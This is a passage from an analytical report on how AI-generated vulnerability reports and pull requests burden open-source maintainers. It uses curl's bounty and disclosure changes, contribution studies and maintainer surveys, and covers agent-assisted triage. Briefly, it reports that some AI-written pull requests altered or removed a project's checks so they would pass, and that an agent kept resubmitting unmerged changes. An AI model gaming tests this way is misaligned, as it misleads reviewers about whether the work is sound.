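This makes the confirmed share hard to interpret, because it depends on the maintainers' standard as well as on the reports. November's 11 per cent would probably have been higher under April's rules.

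In September, before curl enrolled, an Anthropic researcher had used the same service to find curl's first high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. It could, in principle, let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. This required very specific conditions, and a crash was far more likely, but the maintainers brought the next release forward by two weeks. A maintainer who had seen only those 45 findings might be tempted to skip the next batch and could miss a vulnerability like this one.

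### What a bounty pays for

A bounty pays only for results, so people lose the time and money they spend on failed searches. This kept guesses out of maintainers' inboxes only as long as searching took a lot of time or money.

Suppose a report has probability p of being accepted. It costs the sender c to produce, and it earns a reward R if accepted. The project might also ask for a deposit D, which the sender loses if the report is rejected. Then it pays to send the report if

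p > (c + D) ÷ (R + D)

The table uses curl's average bounty of $1,100. The other amounts are invented, including the $50 used for the career value of a CVE credit when there is no bounty.

| Rules | Reward | Cost of a report | Deposit | Worth sending if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, before agents | $1,100 | $300 | none | 27% |
| Bounty, with an agent | $1,100 | $2 | none | 0.2% |
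| Credit only | $50 | $2 | none | 4% |
| Bounty and deposit | $1,100 | $2 | $50 | 4.5% |
| Credit and deposit | $50 | $2 | $50 | 52% |

Agents make vulnerability reports so easy to write that even one with a 1 in 500 chance of being right becomes worth sending. Maintainers' inboxes can therefore fill up even if reporters are as honest as before.

Dropping the bounty raises the threshold about twentyfold in this example, but not to its old level. It also drives off some professionals, as Stenberg expected. A $50 deposit would deter guesses about as well while keeping the reward for experts. Stenberg rejected a deposit because charging people seemed hostile for a project meant to be open, neither curl nor HackerOne had the means to do it, and handling money is a nuisance.

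A project that requires a deposit would also have to decide whether to refund people who report a real bug but mistake it for a vulnerability. They have helped the project, so keeping their $50 seems unfair. But if the project refunds them, people can keep labelling every bug they find a vulnerability without risking their deposit.

These rules work only on people who know that their report may be wrong. Stenberg thought that many senders of slop believed they were helping. The tools encourage this belief. When someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl in May, the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's team spent several hours on them and accepted one. A user who takes "confirmed" at face value believes that p is close to 100 per cent and will be willing to pay a deposit.

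### Other ways to screen reports

Reputation scores are meant to penalize senders for earlier mistakes. HackerOne lowers a person's score when a project rejects their report as not applicable, but a newcomer can escape the penalty by opening another account. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, closed this loophole in early 2026 by requiring a minimum HackerOne score to submit a report. The rule also excludes newcomers who have found their first real flaw.

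Projects can also demand a reproducer, such as a proof of concept. Writing one used to be the hard part of a report, so the demand filtered out people unwilling to do the work. Stenberg writes that it now takes "just a prompt or two". The demand still helps maintainers catch invented crashes, which won't happen when they run the code. It helps much less with the harmless oddities that make up a good part of curl's inbox, because those come with working reproducers. All 45 of the OSS Scanner findings had one.

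Requiring reporters to include a patch would save maintainers more time if the patches were good. In the OSS Scanner batch, some patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. As in Oyama and colleagues' model of bounties, such requirements also burden only the people who report what they find.

The most drastic option is to stop accepting reports. Curl did this for all of July 2026 and called it a "summer of bliss". Customers with paid support contracts still had normal service, while everyone else had to wait until 3 August (daniel.haxx.se, *curl summer of bliss*, 2026). CVE programme rules required curl to answer certain critical reports within 72 hours, but no such case came up.

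The maintainers went back to reviewing new features, and some went on holiday. Stenberg said the decision was possibly the project's best in a long while, and several other projects did the same. The backlog he had feared did not arrive at once. Curl received seven reports in the first week, one of which described a real vulnerability, and the next week was also quiet, according to Stenberg's emails of August 2026.

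The relief was brief. In his weekly email of 5 September 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl had an "extensive queue", most of it from the AI security company Aisle. One quiet month also doesn't show that the pause was safe. Stenberg said in August that he did not yet know whether attackers had gained from it, though he would be surprised if they had.

### Duplicates

Curl also receives the duplicates that Aniszczyk and colleagues describe, some so detailed that people could hardly have written them without AI. Stenberg has not said how many there are. He has also noticed that whenever curl publishes a batch of fixes, "an army" of researchers feeds them to AI models to look for similar mistakes the maintainers missed. This work is useful, but dozens of people may be doing it at the same time.

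Private reporting makes the duplication worse because people can't see what others have already reported. In the spring of 2026, people kept sending the same AI-found bugs to the Linux kernel's private security list. The kernel's developers responded by pushing such bugs towards the public lists, reasoning that a flaw several people can find with the same tool is hardly a secret.

Curl made a similar change on 26 October. Reporters now file anything below high severity as a public issue on GitHub, and only high and critical flaws stay private. Over 90 per cent of submissions in recent years fell below that line. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains how it works:

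1. A maintainer labels the issue as awaiting assessment, and anyone may comment.
2. The maintainers decide whether it is just a bug, a low-severity vulnerability or a medium one, and change the label.
3. They merge the fix as soon as it works.
4. They publish the CVE with the next release, perhaps several weeks later.

Stenberg concedes that the policy doesn't reduce the work each report takes. He hopes that more people will share that work, and that outsiders will spot an incomplete fix before the release instead of after it. But the policy also gives attackers somewhat more time to use the flaw. In the weeks between steps 2 and 4, someone who watches the repository can learn about a vulnerability before a company that relies on its security scanner does.

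### Are vulnerability reports still special?

In June 2026, Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the programming language Go, withdrew advice he had given its new members for years. He had told them that vulnerability reports were different from everything else in a maintainer's inbox, because maintainers had to answer them quickly, investigate them and credit the reporter. Maintainers are free to ignore ordinary bug reports, and *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* drops the distinction.

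He argues that reporters used to provide insight, which was scarce because few people could find such flaws, and confidentiality, which gave maintainers time to ship a fix before attackers had an exploit. In return, maintainers owed reporters their attention. He now thinks that AI models find flaws about as well as almost any researcher, and that maintainers and attackers can both run them. So the insight is no longer scarce, and confidentiality gives little protection against attackers who can use a model to find the same flaw.

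Valsorda argues that deciding which findings are real is the scarce work, and that a stranger can't do much of it for a maintainer who has no reason to trust them. Maintainers, in his view, might as well run a model themselves. Days earlier he had argued that curl's July pause went too far, but by the end of his essay he could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

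Curl's figures mostly support him on the quality of incoming reports. About 15 per cent of outside reports in the spring were vulnerabilities, compared with one in five findings from the Mythos scan and one in nine from OSS Scanner. A week-long review by the security company Trail of Bits, apparently with OpenAI's models, produced 22 issues, of which curl had confirmed one by Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026. These samples are small, and each search covered code that earlier searches had partly cleaned up. Still, there is no sign that outside reports are much better than what a maintainer could get from a tool.

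It is less certain that maintainers can get the tool. Valsorda himself added a footnote saying "sort of", and expected openly available models to catch up within one to three months. In autumn 2025, curl worked through 809 possible problems from Aisle and another company, ZeroPath, and about 15 per cent were real, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October. ZeroPath then gave curl access to its scanner. But when Anthropic offered access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation, Stenberg signed the contract, waited for weeks and finally got a report from somebody else who had access. Curl is one of the best-known open-source projects, so Ruth and Joakim are unlikely to get early access.

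Valsorda's argument also depends on the tools being more interchangeable than they are. Aisle has found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. The high-severity flaw became known in September, after Aisle, ZeroPath, OpenAI's Codex Security and Mythos had all scanned the code, though it may have been newer than some of those scans. An outside finder with a different model or a better method can therefore still report vulnerabilities that maintainers would not have found themselves. Valsorda does make an exception for reporters a project already trusts, which would cover Aisle.

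His case against confidentiality is strong for any flaw that several people report, because each duplicate shows that one more person could find it. But it is in tension with his own point about triage. If attackers also have more candidates than they can check, a list of the real ones would help them most. Public issues labelled as medium-severity vulnerabilities provide that list, often with working reproducers attached.

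Curl's maintainers seem to have drawn this conclusion for the most serious flaws. They kept the details of the September vulnerability secret until the fixed version came out on 14 October, and warned only Linux distributors and paying customers beforehand. For minor flaws they accept the risk, because they think the harm would be small and they need the help. The arrangement depends on reporters not filing a serious flaw in public by mistake. Stenberg considers such a mistake unlikely, since reporters almost never understate what they have found.

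Small projects are in a worse position than curl. By the time curl closed its inbox for July, it had made two to three hundred fixes from AI scans in under a year, so most of the easily found flaws were gone. Stenberg warns that a project's first such scan will probably find a huge number of flaws. Nobody has scanned looseday. If Ruth stops reading reports and doesn't run a model herself, attackers can still use one to look for flaws while no defender is looking.

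A stranger's report about the date that causes the hang would then be her only warning, so in that sense it is as special as ever. Copying curl's public tracker wouldn't help her much. Curl can disclose its minor flaws publicly because they are hard to do harm with, but a public issue about looseday would contain a working attack.

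## What happens when code contributions become cheap to write?

A bad pull request can take more of maintainers' time than a bad vulnerability report, which they only have to reject. If Joakim merges the Finnish month names into looseday's code, he and Ruth will have to keep them working for years. But projects also find future maintainers by reviewing strangers' patches, so a project that stops reviewing them may save time now and run short of people later.

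### What changed in 2025

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Sadia Afroz and colleagues looked for the effects of AI in 1.2 million pull requests and 822,000 issues from 294 popular repositories, dating from 2023 to 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the usual weekly level and variation of each measure in 2023 and 2024, used it to forecast 2025, and compared the forecast with what happened. They also separated out one-time contributors, who had sent exactly one pull request or issue to a repository.

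| 2025 compared with the forecast | Everyone | Repeat contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 6.80% above | 6.91% above | 5.84% above |
| Share of pull requests merged | 1.06% below | 3.45% below | 18.18% below |
| Issues | 8.12% below | 12.40% below | no clear change |
| Share of issues completed | 3.40% below | 8.09% below | 10.30% below |

The extra pull requests came to about 520 a week, or fewer than two per repository on average. If each took five hours to review, as Joakim's did, that would add nearly nine hours of work a week per project. Some projects had far larger increases. Kibana, a data-visualisation tool, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025.

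Repeat contributors sent about 95 per cent of the extra pull requests, so the increase doesn't seem to have come mainly from strangers to the projects. One-time contributors sent about 25 more a week across all 294 repositories, or one extra per project every twelve weeks. This split is rough, because somebody who sends two bad patches to the same project counts as a repeat contributor. The projects also merged a few per cent more pull requests than the forecast implied, because volume rose by more than the merge rate fell.

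One-time contributors fared much worse. Their merge rate was 18.18 per cent below the forecast, at about 41 patches in every 100 instead of about 50. Extra bad patches can explain only part of this fall. If contributors had sent the usual number of good patches, and the 5.84 per cent increase in submissions had consisted entirely of bad ones, the merge rate would have fallen by about 5.5 per cent. But the number of merged patches from one-time contributors was also roughly 13 per cent below the forecast, so either they sent fewer good patches or maintainers rejected patches they would once have accepted.

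More mundane explanations are also possible. AI may have helped some people who would have sent one patch to send two, which would have moved them into the other group. Patches from late 2025 had also had less time to get through review when the researchers collected the data in 2026.

Issue volume fell, although Afroz and colleagues had expected it to rise as well. It rebounded late in the year, and they suggest that coding assistants matured first and agents that scan code for bugs came later. Curl's experience in 2026 fits that explanation. The issue figures are unreliable, though. The researchers ran a placebo test by rerunning the model as if AI had arrived in January 2024, when it should have found no effect. The pull-request measures passed, but the issue measures failed, so issues were probably already changing before 2025.

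Even the pull-request results can't show that AI was the cause. The study has no comparison group of similar projects unaffected by AI, so its estimate of AI's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025, such as growth in GitHub's membership. It also has no data on which contributors used AI and uses the calendar year as a proxy. The researchers removed accounts whose names marked them as bots, so an agent's work is counted only if it was submitted under a person's name or from an unmarked account. This probably understates the rise in agents' contributions.

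### How much of it is slop?

The common claim that a quarter of pull requests are slop comes from the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a Red Hat-sponsored survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. The estimate rises to 31 per cent for projects with more than 50 contributors.

Sources differ on what the respondents were estimating. The Foundation's summary describes it as "low-quality 'AI slop'", and Hilary Carter, who heads the Foundation's research, writes of "low-quality, AI-generated submissions" in a blog post with the same title as the report. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as "low quality or AI-generated", which would include good patches written by agents as well as bad ones written by hand.

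The 25 per cent is also an estimate from 111 respondents rather than a count of pull requests, as Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report*. The Foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social channels and those of partners such as Red Hat, and its invitation to the *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development* offered a discount on training courses. Maintainers fed up with slop may have been keener to answer.

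The survey is better evidence of how maintainers feel. Among those working on large projects, 64 per cent said reviews now took longer, and 63 per cent named burnout as a concern, slightly more than the share who named the quality of contributions.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as slop. It found 1,786 in 76 repositories by the end of July 2026. Two Python projects, Transformers and click, accounted for 42 per cent of them, and half of the 76 repositories had flagged fewer than five.

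These two results are far apart. The repositories that Afroz and colleagues studied received about 28 pull requests a week each in 2025. If one in four was slop, each project would get about seven a week, yet maintainers of a typical project in the labelling study flagged fewer than five in two years. The samples differ, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. Most maintainers probably close bad pull requests without labelling them, and Raskin and colleagues call their count a lower bound. The true share could be almost anywhere between the two results.

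The labels are more useful for showing when the problem grew. Maintainers flagged 62 of the pull requests opened in January 2026 and 342 of those opened in May, and the number stayed near that level in June and July. So most of the growth came after the period that Afroz and colleagues studied. Some of it may only reflect the growing popularity of the word "slop".

### Rules and checks

*To Ban or not to Ban?* describes three approaches among 67 projects and communities that had written rules about AI. Some ban AI contributions on the grounds that nobody can be sure where the code came from or what licence applies to it. That reason would apply even if reviewing took no time. Others allow AI on conditions, such as disclosing its use and having a person take responsibility for the result. A third group applies its existing quality standards and limits on reviewer workload to everyone.

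It isn't clear how common such rules are. *To Ban or not to Ban?* found that 37 of GitHub's 800 most-starred repositories had them by February 2026. In the Linux Foundation survey, 35 per cent of the 119 people who answered said their project had a formal policy permitting AI, and 10 per cent said it banned AI. Rules may have spread quickly between the two studies, or the survey may have reached unusually well-organised projects.

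Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about possible defences, then asked 229 contributors and maintainers how likely they were to adopt each one. The effort ratings come from the interviews.

| Defence | Likely to adopt it | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automatic tests and checks | 73% | low |
| Closing oversized or unapproved changes without review | 71% | low |
| Making contributors show that they understand the change | 67% | medium |
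| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% | low |
| Asking for a plan or permission before review | 62% | medium |
| Vouching by trusted members, or proof of identity | 39% | high |
| Bringing in more people to triage | 34% | high |

The answers show which defences people would accept, not whether those defences work. The only option that adds reviewers ranked last, presumably because most projects have nobody to add. The labelled pull requests give some idea of how the other options would perform.

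Automatic checks would miss most of this slop. Maintainers cited a failed build for only 42 of the flagged pull requests, though they may close other failing ones without labeling them. An agent can run a project's tests before it submits anything, and in a couple of cases the pull request altered or removed the checks so that it would pass.

Size limits would also miss most of the flagged pull requests, because the median one changed 37 lines in two files. They are more useful against the rare very large one. According to *To Ban or not to Ban?*, a member of the Node.js technical steering committee once submitted 19,000 lines generated with Claude Code, and over 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. A rule for newcomers would not have helped there, because the author was an insider.

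Disclosure rules depend on contributors being honest. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 14 per cent of the flagged pull requests, and after a maintainer asked in fewer than 2 per cent. Zorz reports that about one in five contributors in the Linux Foundation survey never mention it. A written rule lets maintainers close a pull request without arguing about the code, and the reason they gave most often was a breach of the AI policy. But if maintainers treat disclosed work more harshly, contributors have a good reason not to disclose AI use.

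Asking contributors to explain their change filters them more like the effort of writing code once did. Someone who has used looseday with Finnish dates can say in two sentences why the change is needed and what they tried first, but an agent can write those sentences too. Afroz and colleagues think that understanding of a project is harder to fake throughout a discussion with a reviewer, but they don't say how quickly agents will learn to do it. A long discussion also takes up the time that the rule was meant to save.

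Vouching lets maintainers judge a person once and then trust their later work more readily. But genuine newcomers usually have no record and know nobody on the project. The Transformers project has an automatic check that flags authors partly for having new GitHub accounts, and many students sending their first patch have new accounts too. A patient attacker, however, can deliberately build up a good record.

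### Closing the project to outsiders

Some maintainers have stopped trying to separate good contributions from bad. In January 2026, the drawing tool tldraw announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outside contributors, according to the software company Telerik. The compiler project LLVM took a milder approach that month, requiring a human in the loop for AI-generated contributions, according to the timeline *OSS Is Going Just Great*. Geerling notes in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that GitHub has since added a way to disable pull requests entirely.

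Closing a project to outside contributions is the only one of these measures that takes almost no maintainer time and blocks every outside patch, including the good ones. The code stays open, so a user who fixes a bug can keep the fix in their own copy. But other users don't get the fix, and they remain exposed if the bug was a security problem.

A project can also close to outside contributors without announcing it. Afroz and colleagues studied a mailing list for open-source mentors, where people said they had stopped assigning issues to newcomers or had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. One wrote that several Python groups were taking the year off because of burnout.

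### Where new maintainers come from

People usually become maintainers gradually. They use a package, send a small patch, get a helpful review and send a few more, and eventually somebody gives them the right to accept other people's changes. Afroz and colleagues argue that barriers to contributing cut off the supply of new maintainers. Maintainers choose the barriers that are easiest to put up because they bring immediate relief, and the project looks healthy for years because the current maintainers are still there. The researchers call this a "rigidity trap".

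Whether looseday should stay open depends a good deal on how quickly Ruth and Joakim can recognise slop. Suppose that 50 genuine newcomers each need five hours of review and help, and that one of them becomes a maintainer who gives the project 600 hours over the following years. Another 150 pull requests are slop. The maintainers could put up a barrier that stops all the slop but also drives away half of the newcomers. With these invented numbers, the net result in maintainer-hours is:

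| | Slop takes 10 minutes to reject | Slop takes 3 hours to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 325 gained | 100 lost |
| With the barrier | 175 gained | 175 gained |

The barrier is a mistake if slop takes reviewers little time to reject, but sensible if it takes them a lot. The contributions labelled as slop seem closer to the first case, since maintainers typically closed them within about six hours, with a single comment. But six hours is how long the contributions stayed open, which may have little to do with how long anyone spent reviewing them. Slop that fools a reviewer for three hours may also never get labelled.

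The table omits the value of the newcomers' patches. It also gives all hours equal weight, although Ruth and Joakim spend theirs now and the 600 hours come later, if at all. The newcomer they train may end up maintaining a different package. Much of the benefit of teaching people therefore goes to other projects, as does much of the benefit of fixing flaws.

AI may also make teaching less rewarding. Some of the mentors said they used to be able to tell from a newcomer's mistakes what the person had misunderstood, and enjoyed helping. When AI has hidden the mistakes, they can't tell what to explain, or whether anybody is there to learn from it.

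AI could also bring in more future maintainers. In the Linux Foundation survey, 71 per cent of maintainers said AI made it easier for newcomers to start contributing. But more maintainers thought new contributors now needed extra mentoring than thought they needed less. *OSS Is Going Just Great* lists a study by Shen and Tamkin, who found that developers using AI learned less and were worse at debugging. So a project might gain contributors but have fewer who could take it over. The analyst firm RedMonk similarly complains in *oss summit 2026* (2026) that the number of would-be contributors has shot up in many cases while the number of maintainers has not.

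The evidence covers only the early steps of this argument. Projects merged fewer patches from one-time contributors in 2025 than the forecast implied, many maintainers favour low-effort barriers, and some projects have closed to outsiders. Nobody has shown that these projects will end up with fewer maintainers. Barriers could even keep the number of maintainers higher for a while, because they may retain people who would otherwise quit. If slop drives Ruth away, looseday immediately loses half its maintainers, whereas the newcomers she turns away might never have stayed.

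To settle the question, researchers would have to compare projects that closed with similar ones that stayed open, and count the active maintainers in each several years later. It is too early to do this for tldraw, which closed less than a year ago.

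## How much work can agents take off maintainers?

Ruth and Joakim can also hand some of the reading to an agent of their own. About three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey vet contributions with AI. Accepted fixes per maintainer-hour, the measure that Pesoli and colleagues propose, can show whether this helps. An agent raises that number if a person can check its work quickly, but lowers it if the person reads the agent's attempt and then has to do the job anyway.

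### What maintainers use agents for

In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) followed 120,918 bug reports from January 2024 to September 2026. They chose 100 projects at random from 376 popular and fairly busy GitHub repositories, and added the Linux kernel. One AI model labelled what people did in each discussion, a second model repeated the labelling, and three reviewers settled the disagreements by hand.

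AI was involved in 0.07 per cent of maintainers' replies in 2024 and 3.40 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. That is far below three in four, but the study counts a reply only if a bot wrote it or its author mentioned using AI. If a maintainer asks a chatbot about a crash and then answers in her own words without mentioning it, her reply doesn't count. Five projects produced 63.6 per cent of the AI-involved replies in 2026.

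Validation made up 55.92 per cent of the AI-involved actions (40.10 per cent were investigations of the code and 15.82 per cent were attempts to reproduce or test a fault). Suggesting fixes and checking patches made up 31.98 per cent, and triage, which in this study means asking for details and looking for duplicates, made up only 12.10 per cent. The study also counts other contributors to the project as "maintainers". These shares of actions show where people try agents, but they don't measure how many hours the agents save.

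### Sorting issues and removing duplicates

An agent can label a new issue, ask for missing details and search for earlier reports of the same bug. In a GitHub survey of over 500 maintainers, 60 per cent asked for help with triage and 30 per cent for help with duplicates. A person still has to check any issue the agent proposes to close and any bug that might be a security hole.

Sorting is a fairly small part of the work, though. In Liu and colleagues' data, bug reports without known AI involvement received an average of two maintainer actions in their first 30 days, of which 0.41 were requests for information or checks for duplicates. An agent that did all of this sorting perfectly would therefore remove about a fifth of the actions, and probably a smaller share of the time, since asking for a version number is quicker than tracing a crash.

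Most of the evidence that AI saves maintainers time is testimony. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* concludes that AI can help maintainers investigate, prioritise and respond faster, but GitHub was assessing its own funding programme, which supplied the tools.

Removing duplicates may matter more for security reports, because they come in bursts. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF estimates in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and that some now receive hundreds at once. Aniszczyk and colleagues think AI shows the most promise for maintainers in triage and handling duplicates. An agent can group a hundred reports by the function they concern, but two reports about the same function may describe different flaws. If the agent merges them, a maintainer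 may fix one flaw and close the report of the other without reading it. A good safeguard is to run every proof of concept in the group against the fix, which an agent can also do.

Maintainers' own agents can produce duplicates too. *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, a developer's blog post, describes how the coding agent Jules kept opening pull requests on two small projects while their maintainer was on a cruise. He came home to more than 120 pull requests for about five different changes, which Jules had resubmitted every day because he hadn't merged them. Jules had found real issues, but none of the changes was quite right.

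Stopping unwanted reports before anyone sends them takes less work than dealing with them afterwards. Aniszczyk and colleagues advise projects to write down how they expect people to use the software and which dangers they don't cover. A reporter's agent can then drop findings that fall outside those limits. In *Maintainer input and code review*, the bug hunter devdanzin (2026) welcomed a similar suggestion, and already adapts the format of AI-assisted reports to each project's requests. Among the invalid AI-involved reports that Liu and colleagues studied, maintainers rejected 25.38 per cent because the software was behaving as expected and 22.54 per cent because the matter was out of scope. A clear written policy might have prevented up to half of the invalid reports, if reporters' agents had read it.

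### Reproducing a flaw

An agent can reproduce the hang in looseday by installing the affected version, feeding it the long date and recording what happens. It can then shorten the date until the hang disappears, and try other versions to find when the flaw appeared. Ruth has to check that the test uses looseday as a real program would, because an agent can produce a crash by calling an internal function with input that no visitor could send.

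Reporters' results suggest that reproducing bugs is a good use of AI. Liu and colleagues found that the odds of a maintainer confirming a bug were 2.25 times as high when the reporter had used AI to reproduce it, after adjusting for the project, the date and several features of the report. Using AI to write the report made no clear difference. But maintainers rejected 23.5 per cent of openly AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.1 per cent of the others, though the first figure is based on only eight rejections out of 34.

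The researchers also tested their advice on 53 bugs that AI had found through fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs). They shortened each reproducer, ran it on the latest version and had a colleague check for misuse of the software. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the bugs, or 69.81 per cent, compared with 25.51 per cent in the main dataset. They rejected two and had not yet ruled on most of the rest. Some of the difference must come from fuzzing, which yields a crash that anyone can rerun, and the percentages don't account for the time the researchers spent checking.

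### Reviewing a change

An agent can summarise a pull request, trace which other code it affects, and point out likely mistakes. Joakim still has to decide whether he wants the feature and whether he trusts the change enough to publish it.

It is unclear whether review agents save time. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cihan and colleagues in which pull requests took longer to close, on average, after automated review tools were introduced. A pull request can stay open for days while nobody looks at it, so this doesn't prove that reviewers worked longer. But each comment from an agent, even a wrong one, is another thing for somebody to read and answer.

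### Writing a fix and a test

An agent asked to stop the hang might make looseday reject any input longer than 100 characters. That would probably work, but it could break a program that passes in whole sentences and relies on looseday to find the date. Joakim has to decide whether this matters and look for other inputs that cause the same hang. He should also check that the agent's new test fails on the old code, because a test that passes with or without the fix doesn't show that the fix works.

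Automatic repair was already fairly advanced in 2025. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) describes a pipeline that searched GitHub for one vulnerable code pattern, confirmed each case by exploiting it, had GPT-4 write a patch and reported the result to the maintainers. The pipeline identified 1,756 vulnerable projects.

In August of that year, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source code without human help. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, at an average of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. The organisers judged patches largely with automatic tests, so the contest left out most of what Joakim does after a patch arrives.

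Agents have since found flaws in ordinary projects that maintainers thought worth fixing. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* lists the discoveries of a system that grew out of one of the finalist teams. Maintainers have fixed seven of the eight flaws the system found in OpenLDAP, ImageMagick, simdutf and Mongoose. The list doesn't show how many of those fixes used the system's own patches.

A report can correctly identify a flaw but propose the wrong fix. In the valid reports studied by Liu and colleagues, maintainers rejected about a third of the proposed fixes, with or without AI. They used 16.87 per cent of openly AI-generated fixes and 20.73 per cent of others. Adjusting for the date widens the gap, but only 83 fixes were openly AI-generated.

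People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. The research organisation METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. In newer results, published in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits 4 per cent less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. Many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so METR thought the true saving was probably larger. The 2025 slowdown is therefore out of date as a measure of the tools, but the gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times is still a good reason to distrust maintainers' impressions of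 time saved.

### Who looks after agent-written code

A fix also has to be maintained. Sawada and colleagues compared 508 files that agents had created in 100 popular repositories with 508 human-written files from the same projects and period. They counted later commits (recorded changes) to each file until the end of January 2026. People made about 83 per cent of the 1,543 commits to the agent-written files.

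People made an even larger share of the commits to the human-written files, about 93 per cent, so their share of the commits to agent-written files is not in itself a sign that agents leave a mess to clean up. On average, people made about 2.5 commits per agent-written file, 19 per cent fewer than the 3.1 per human-written file. Bug fixes made up 11.73 per cent of the changes to agent-written files and 16.76 per cent of the changes to human-written files.

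The comparison doesn't show that agents write better code, either. Agents may have received the easier files, or developers may have avoided code they didn't understand, as the researchers point out. Commits also vary enormously in how long they take. The study identified agents by the name on the commit, so an agent's change counted as human work if a developer committed it under her own name. The files date from before August 2025, when agents were considerably weaker.

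### Preparing a release

An agent can draft the release notes and security advisory, suggest a version number, and check which older versions need the fix. Ruth or Joakim must confirm that the advisory names the right versions and that the package contains only what they meant to publish. They should keep final approval, since a mistake reaches every user who updates automatically.

Finding missing fixes looks like the most promising of these jobs. Many projects support several versions at once, and a maintainer may fix the newest one but forget an older one that people still install. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) says these "backport gaps" used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. Attackers can look for them too. There is little evidence yet of how many hours agents save in preparing releases.

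### The MDASH pilot

In November 2026 GitHub and Microsoft published the results of a pilot in which they did most of the early work before contacting a maintainer. MDASH is Microsoft's name for a system in which teams of AI agents look for flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*, describes it. The pilot covered AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), sets out the stages:

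1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code.
2. GitHub Security Lab, a team of security researchers, removed duplicates.
3. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a solution. This took about two days per project.
4. The maintainers received 99 private reports.
5. By 15 November they had fixed 55 of the flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release.

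Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the scan had produced "thousands" of raw findings. If that means at least 2,000, no more than one finding in twenty became a report. 商傳媒 does not report how many findings were dropped at the second and third stages separately, so the other nineteen could have been false alarms or repeats of the same flaw, and the difference matters a lot in judging the model.

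An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 to 60 minutes before any fixing could start. At that rate, the six projects would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read 2,000 raw findings, compared with 50 to 99 hours for 99 reports. Nobody would have read all 2,000 findings, so the 1,000 to 2,000 hours measure the work that checking prevented more than the time maintainers got back.

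The maintainers had fixed 56 per cent of the reported flaws. The accepted share may well be higher, because the other 44 reports could include flaws confirmed but not yet fixed. Only 14 per cent had led to a released fix. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that Express joined a three-week pause in security work in September and October because its maintainers had so little time.

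Other large searches have led to fixes for a much smaller share of flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 per cent (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a narrower count. After seven months, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck could find only 217 fixes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with Mythos.

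People had checked Anthropic's reports too, so checking alone can't explain the difference. The number of reports per project can't explain it either, since it was about 16 in the pilot and 7 in Anthropic's campaign. The pilot's reports came with worked-out solutions, and its six projects had all received money from GitHub's security fund, so their maintainers may have had more time or more practice. Because the projects were hand-picked and there was no comparison group, the pilot can't show which of these factors mattered.

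Follow-up also seems to matter. GitHub Security Lab researcher Peter Stöckli says in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026) that 95 per cent of the lab's usual reports lead to a fix. The team checks every report by hand and includes a proof of concept, then answers maintainers' questions, works with them on the fix and helps test it.

### What a maintainer gets for an hour

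The pilot's results don't include the hours maintainers spent, so nobody can calculate its accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. The Looseday example gives a rough idea of where the gains could come from. The table uses the same invented figures as before: one unchecked report in five is real, checking a report takes four hours, writing a fix takes six, and making a release takes two. It also assumes that Ruth needs an hour to read a report somebody else has checked, and that a good draft fix halves the fixing time.

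| What Ruth receives | Maintainer-hours per accepted fix | Fixes per 100 maintainer-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked reports | 28 | 3.6 |
| Unchecked reports, with her own agent's test results (half an hour each to read) | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Reports that the sender has checked | 9 | 11 |
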